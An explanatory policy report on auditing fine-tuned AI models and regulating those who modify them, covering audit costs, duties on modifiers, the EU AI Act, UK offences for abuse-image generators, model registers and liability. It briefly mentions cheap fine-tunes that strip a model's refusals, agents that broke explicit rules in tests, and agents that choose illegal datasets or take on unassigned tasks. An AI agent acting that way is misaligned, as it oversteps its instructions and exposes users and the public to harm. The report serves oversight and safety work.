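Fine-tuning services are in the best position to audit because they have the training data and both versions of the model, and they can act before the customer downloads the weights. They are also the only companies that could check most private models. Egler and colleagues' average job cost $120 to train, so a $1 audit added less than 1%. The same audit would add between 2.5% and 7% to a job that costs $15 to $40, but it would raise the price of the thirty-cent job to $1.30. A service could scan every adapter for almost nothing and use the agent only on suspicious files, larger models and a random sample of the rest.

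Hubs have the weights of every public model and can see new uploads immediately. Hugging Face gained about 2,500 models a day in the first part of 2026, so auditing each one at $1 would cost around $900,000 a year, which a company of its size could afford. But the audits would be less reliable without the training data, and people would still have to review thousands of flags.

Upstream developers could build and publish an introspection adapter for each popular base model, as Shenoy and colleagues did for Llama 3.3 70B. A developer that already tests its own models has much of the necessary expertise, but it has less reason to pay to find faults in strangers' derivatives, especially if the results make its base model look unsafe.

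A government institute or an independent group would be a better choice than a hub to run random surveys, because a hub might not want to publish an embarrassing result. Testing 2,995 models would cost about $3,000 with single agents, or at least $30,000 with groups of ten. Repeating the survey every few months could show whether harmful models were becoming more common, which download counts and user reports cannot show.

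Outside auditors may also need special access to the models that do the auditing. Egler and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4 partly because Anthropic's more powerful Opus 4 refused to work with some of the dangerous material. An institute that wanted to use the strongest available model might first have to go through vetting like that for cyber and biology research.

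## Who is responsible: duties, registers and offences

An audit that finds a harmful fine-tune achieves little unless somebody is required to act on the result. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025), written for the EU and the UK, discusses who that should be. Governments could place duties on the people who modify models, make upstream developers limit what modifications can do, or rely on liability law and voluntary guidance. Each approach may be hard to apply to a person who spends thirty cents and has an agent do the fine-tuning.

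### Duties on the person who modifies the model

Direct duties on modifiers would let a regulator act against whoever made a harmful change instead of waiting for the upstream developer. Honest modifiers would also know what the law required of them. The main objection is that the duties would cover so many people. Williams and colleagues expect the burden to fall hardest on small companies, some of which would leave the market or ignore the rules. They also expect the regulator to have far more people to supervise. A modifier may also know too little about the base model to notice what the fine-tuning has broken.

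Any such law would therefore have to cover only some modifiers. Williams and colleagues list fifteen possible criteria, including the modifier's size, the cost of the change and the subject of the data. They want criteria that track risk and are easy to measure but hard to game. However, the criteria that are easy to measure track risk poorly. They judge that limits based on cost, compute or the amount of data would all miss a small training run that removes safeguards.

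Williams and colleagues propose that a modifier should have duties only if the law already regulates the base model. The modifier must also have intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way, or have some other reason to believe that the change created an unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the upstream developer or heavy use of compute. They suggest that "heavy" might mean 10% of the threshold for regulating base models. With the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, that would be about 28,000 of the ten-hour H100 jobs described earlier.

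A modifier who meets the test would have to register with an authority and describe the base model, the changes and the intended use. The modifier would also have to show that the risk is acceptable or that new safeguards have reduced it.

A fine-tune of Qwen3-0.6B would be exempt because its base model is far too small for the law to regulate. But someone who had an agent remove the refusals from a very large regulated model would have duties, however little the job cost. This is a clear improvement on compute thresholds.

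The test works less well for accidents. A user who approved a plan listing the hardware and the price may not know that the training weakened the model's refusals, and the agent's knowledge can't count because an agent is not a legal person. A regulator could warn everyone that fine-tuning often has this effect, which would make it harder for users to claim they didn't know. But then nearly everyone who fine-tuned a regulated model would have to register.

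A duty to register might help prosecutors even though criminals would not register, because it is easier to prove that someone failed to register than that they meant to cause harm.

### Duties on upstream developers

Upstream developers are fewer and richer, and several already take some of the precautions a law might require. They could test how modifications affect risk, leave a safety margin for likely changes, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning jobs and refuse dangerous ones. One example in Williams and colleagues' paper is a ban on modifications that use more than 10% of the original training compute, which would not cover the thirty-cent job because it uses less than a millionth of that compute.

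Most of these measures require the model to stay on the developer's servers, and Williams and colleagues accept that many would be impractical for open models. Alibaba could have tested Qwen3-0.6B or filtered its training data before release, but it can't monitor or refuse a fine-tuning job on someone else's machine. Strict duties could also lead developers of closed models to forbid fine-tuning or to store customers' conversations for longer. A company might set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do.

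### Voluntary guidance

Guidance needs no new law. Williams and colleagues would advise modifiers to choose base models with proper documentation, avoid changes that are likely to increase risk, test the model if they suspect a problem, and report incidents. A fraudster would ignore this advice, and a dental practice that leaves fine-tuning to an agent would probably never read it.

Even if small developers don't read government guidance, their agents might. Hugging Face could add a line to its fine-tuning skill telling the agent to test the model's refusals before uploading it. That line would probably reach more small developers than a government document would, but it would not be enough by itself, since agents broke explicit rules in Rank and colleagues' tests.

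| Approach | Thirty-cent fine-tune of a small open model | Cheap removal of refusals from a large regulated open model |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on modifiers, as proposed | Exempt | Covered if the person knew |
| Duties on upstream developers | Only precautions before release | Only precautions before release |
| Voluntary guidance | Useful if the agent follows it | Easily ignored |
| Liability law | Applies after harm, if the victim can find someone able to pay | The same |

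Williams and colleagues recommend that governments publish guidance now and, when regulating upstream developers, require them to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. They recommend adding duties for modifiers only if serious harm continues. In 2025 they found verified cases of harm "surprisingly scarce", partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the damage. The evidence on image generators is now much better, and includes the nearly 35,000 deepfake variants found on Civitai and Hugging Face. For text models, waiting for evidence is reasonable only if someone investigates whether the models involved in fraud and other crimes were fine-tuned.

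### Comparisons with medicines and aircraft

Regulators of other dangerous products already deal with people who modify someone else's design. A company that makes a generic drug must show that it matches the original, for example in active ingredient, form and strength. In the EU and the UK, a manufacturer can make a minor change to an approved drug by notifying the regulator, but needs approval for a change that could affect safety. Williams and colleagues suggest that a modified model might also have to match the original on safety tests.

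In aviation, a company that wants to add new wingtips to an existing aircraft needs a supplemental type certificate. It has to show that the whole aircraft is still safe with the new part, not just that the part is well made. An extensive redesign may need an entirely new certificate. The principle of assessing the whole product applies well to fine-tuning, since training a model on harmless patient emails can still weaken its refusals.

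Both systems rely on a regulator having approved the original product. Nobody approves Qwen3-0.6B before release, so there is no official standard for a fine-tune to match. Certification is also affordable for an aircraft modification, which is a large commercial project, but not for a thirty-cent model.

Food law may be a better guide for small models. EU food businesses must be able to identify who supplied each product and which businesses they sold it to. A similar rule for AI would require anyone who modifies a model to record the base model and, where possible, who received the modified version. Software could do most of this automatically. The records would help investigators trace a fault, though they would not prevent harm.

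### When a new use creates new duties

The EU's AI Act has a separate set of rules that don't depend on compute. They apply to AI systems, which are finished products that may contain a general-purpose model. Some systems are "high-risk" because of their purpose, such as screening job applicants, or because they perform a safety function in certain regulated products.

A person can become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else built. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that this happens if the person gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose or substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the system, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's purpose.

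In one of CERRE's examples, a company builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose chatbot. The tool sends the chatbot a job description and a batch of CVs and gets back a ranked shortlist. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system without training anything.

A dental practice that fine-tunes a model to answer routine patient emails would probably have no such duties. If it spent another thirty cents on a model to rank applicants for a receptionist's job, it probably would have them, because the Act also covers systems that people build for their own use. The practice would have to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation, arrange human oversight, assess the system against the Act's requirements and register it in an EU database. Providers can exempt a system with a listed use if they conclude that it poses no significant risk, for instance because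 it only does preparatory work, but an authority can overrule them.

The boundary is unclear in everyday use. CERRE describes an employer that gives all its staff a general assistant, which the personnel department then uses to summarise CVs and compare candidates. If this counts as a new purpose, many employers will become providers of high-risk systems. Agents make the problem harder because they may take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned. The Act's rule depends on someone having changed the system's purpose, and CERRE considers this rule poorly suited to agents.

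Small changes can also add up. An employer that retrains its screening system on the past year's applications may slightly change how it treats different groups of people. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, though it warns about the extra paperwork. The one-third rule for general-purpose models has no such check.

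CERRE generally wants to keep routine updates out of the stricter regime. Companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, would benefit from this, although CERRE says its conclusions are independent.

Most of these rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026 the EU's Council and Parliament agreed to postpone them to fixed dates in late 2027 or 2028. When CERRE's paper appeared in June, the two institutions had not yet formally adopted the change.

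### Criminal offences based on a model's purpose

Criminal law can target a harmful purpose no matter how little the model cost. The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer one. The term includes programs, electronic information and services, so an adapter file would count. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

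British law already banned child sexual abuse images, including those made with AI, but not the fine-tuned models that produce them. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train ordinary image generators on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such material, found a web page with links to models for generating images of 128 named victims.

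To convict the maker of a model, prosecutors must prove that the defendant made or adapted it and that it was for creating such images. They don't have to prove that anyone used it. Ministers settled this wording in March 2026 through an amendment that Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, called a minor drafting change (Hansard, 2026). A person who possesses or supplies a model has a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. That defence does not cover making or adapting one.

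An agent can't be a defendant, so a court would probably treat it as a tool of the person who gave the instructions. If that person asked for an abusive model, the agent's log would be strong evidence. The case would be harder if a user asked for an ordinary image generator and didn't know that the agent had chosen a dataset containing illegal images. The user could argue that the model was never "for use" in creating abuse images, but the Act doesn't address this situation.

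The government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act contains no general exemption for them, so their protection depends on the offence covering only models for creating abuse images. Auditors have a similar concern, because testing a suspect model normally means possessing it. The Act provides defences for work to prevent or investigate crime, for the intelligence agencies and for Ofcom, the communications regulator. It also lets a minister authorise other organisations to hold such models for testing.

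The offence was not yet in force in late July 2026. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State decides when it will start.

A similar offence for intimate images has been in force since June 29, 2026. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers anyone who makes, adapts, supplies or offers a generator of fake intimate images. The responsible ministers called it a ban on "nudification tools" in their *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026). The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives police guidance on enforcing it.

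| | Child sexual abuse images | Intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering a generator | Making, adapting, supplying or offering a generator |
| Test of purpose | The thing was made or adapted for creating such images | A reasonable person would consider it made or supplied for that use |
| Main defence | No knowledge or cause for suspicion, for possession or supply only | All reasonable steps to prevent use without consent |
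| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 3 years |
| Status | Not in force in late July 2026 | In force since June 29, 2026 |

The reasonable-person test makes the intimate-image offence easier to prove, because prosecutors don't have to show what the defendant intended. A court could consider the model's name, its training photographs and how its maker advertised it. Many of the deepfake adapters on Civitai had descriptions that would make good evidence. British law also punishes people who create such images or ask others to. Those offences took effect on February 6, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Provisions regarding intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act*. The American Take It Down Act is aimed at publishing the images rather than making the tools.

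Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that both new British offences apply to companies as well as individuals. A company's directors can also be guilty if they consented to or connived at the crime. The offences extend to British nationals and companies acting abroad, but usually wouldn't reach a foreigner uploading from another country.

A hub does not commit either offence by storing a user's model if it didn't know what the model was when the user uploaded it and promptly removes it after finding out. This gives hubs a reason to act on complaints but not to search for illegal models, because auditing uploads would reveal more models that they must remove, and if they never look they can truthfully say they didn't know. It is unclear whether an automated flag counts as knowledge when, as in the earlier example, only 15% of flagged models are bad.

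England already has a suitable offence for scam models. Under the Fraud Act 2006, it is a crime to make, adapt or supply an article, including a program or electronic data, knowing that it is designed for fraud or intending someone to use it for fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years. The law applies even if the model cost only thirty cents, but the police still have to find it.

### Registers of models and services

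With a register, regulators could learn which models exist before anyone complains about them. The EU's database of high-risk systems will only partly do this, because it lists systems by use and will not show every fine-tune of a given base model. CERRE also finds that someone who modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the original provider. An EU database of models and modifications would need an entry for each base model, with links to its derivatives and the people responsible for them. The registration duty that Williams and colleagues propose would supply some of those links, but only for risky changes to regulated models.

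China has the most developed system of this kind. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023. A company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The duty has no compute threshold, so a cheap fine-tune can fall under it. The measures exempt research and internal tools that a company does not offer to the public.

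A fine-tuned model generally needs its own filing if it powers a public service. An app that uses an already filed model without changing it can usually use a simpler local registration. A technical standard published in 2024 required applicants to have a bank of at least 2,000 questions and test the model on at least 1,000 of them, with acceptable answers at least 90% of the time. It also required companies that built on another developer's model to choose one that had been filed.

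The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, reported 302 filed services and 105 local registrations at the end of 2024. The number of filed services had reached 346 by the end of March 2025 and has grown since. Hugging Face, at its early 2026 pace, gains 346 public models in less than three and a half hours. China can keep its list short because it registers services, so someone who only uploads an adapter to a hub probably doesn't need to file.

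| Register | What triggers an entry | Would it list a thirty-cent fine-tune? |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | A high-risk use | Only if someone uses it in a high-risk system |
| Williams and colleagues' proposal | A risky change to a regulated base model | No, if the base is small |
| China's filings | A public service that could influence opinion | Yes, if it powers such a service |
| Hugging Face | Uploading a public model | Yes, though the uploader can leave out the base |

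A register of every public model would be much harder to run. Hugging Face gains 2,500 models a day, and spending ten minutes on each would take officials 417 hours, or about 52 people working eight-hour shifts. Agents could fill in the forms for almost nothing, but nobody would have checked the entries, and the register would have the same gaps and errors as Hugging Face's existing tags.

The register's entries would be more reliable if fine-tuning services automatically produced signed records. If a flawed base model were recalled, officials could then contact the makers of registered models derived from it, but not people who had trained models at home and never registered them. The register also couldn't show how a model behaves, because the form would be the same for a good fine-tune and a harmful one.

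A smaller register is more realistic. It could list powerful base models, services that many people use and changes that deliberately remove safeguards. Officials would have time to read the entries, and omitting a model from it would be more serious than forgetting to register a hobby project.

### Liability when nobody reviewed the agent's choices

Suppose the dental practice's agent trains a model that gives a patient dangerous advice about an infection. The practice approved a plan that listed a price and a running time, but nobody read the data or tested the model. The patient will want to know who must pay.

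Tort law, the part of civil law that deals with wrongful harm, generally requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. Williams and colleagues think it could apply to downstream developers without detailed rules for every new technique. Someone who adapts a model for a particular field may foresee harm there more easily than the upstream developer. A dental practice, for example, knows that patients may act on advice about infections.

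The practice probably couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was about wrong information, not fine-tuning, and it does not bind courts elsewhere, but it shows how a court can hold a company responsible for a system that no employee was supervising at the time.

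The patient would still have to prove that the practice was careless. American courts sometimes compare the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Skipping the precaution is careless if

B < P × L

Suppose one such model in a thousand causes an injury costing $10,000, an expected loss of $10 per model. The cheapest audit that Egler and colleagues tested cost about $1 and caught roughly a fifth of harmful models. If it did equally well here, it would prevent $2 of expected loss per model, so skipping it would look careless. If the injury cost only $1,000, the audit would prevent 20 cents of expected loss, and a court might excuse skipping it. The injury rate and costs are invented, but the example suggests that a model's low price doesn't excuse failing to test it when people's health is at stake.

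Official guidance could clarify the standard, because a court may consider it when deciding what reasonable care requires. If the government advised every business to test a fine-tuned model's refusals, a business that had not done so would be harder to defend.

The patient might also sue the upstream developer, the fine-tuning service or the company that sells the agent. Each could blame another party, a situation Chan and colleagues warned about in 2023. Contracts between these companies can decide who ultimately pays. Tinker's terms, for example, make the customer responsible for everything that happens on the account. But the patient never agreed to those terms, so the terms would not normally prevent a claim against the service.

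From December 9, 2026, EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive, under which some victims will not have to prove carelessness. The directive treats software as a product, and a victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, takes on a manufacturer's liability. The directive excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a free adapter would probably be exempt, but a company that sells an app containing it would not.

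Liability law does little about deliberate misuse. A scammer may be anonymous or have no money, and the victim of a fraudulent email usually can't tell which model wrote it. Williams and colleagues expect victims to struggle even against an honest business, because the developer has most of the evidence. One reform they mention is a presumption of responsibility, which would require the developer to disprove fault instead of making the victim prove it. Agents already record their commands and results, so keeping the necessary evidence would cost a business almost nothing.
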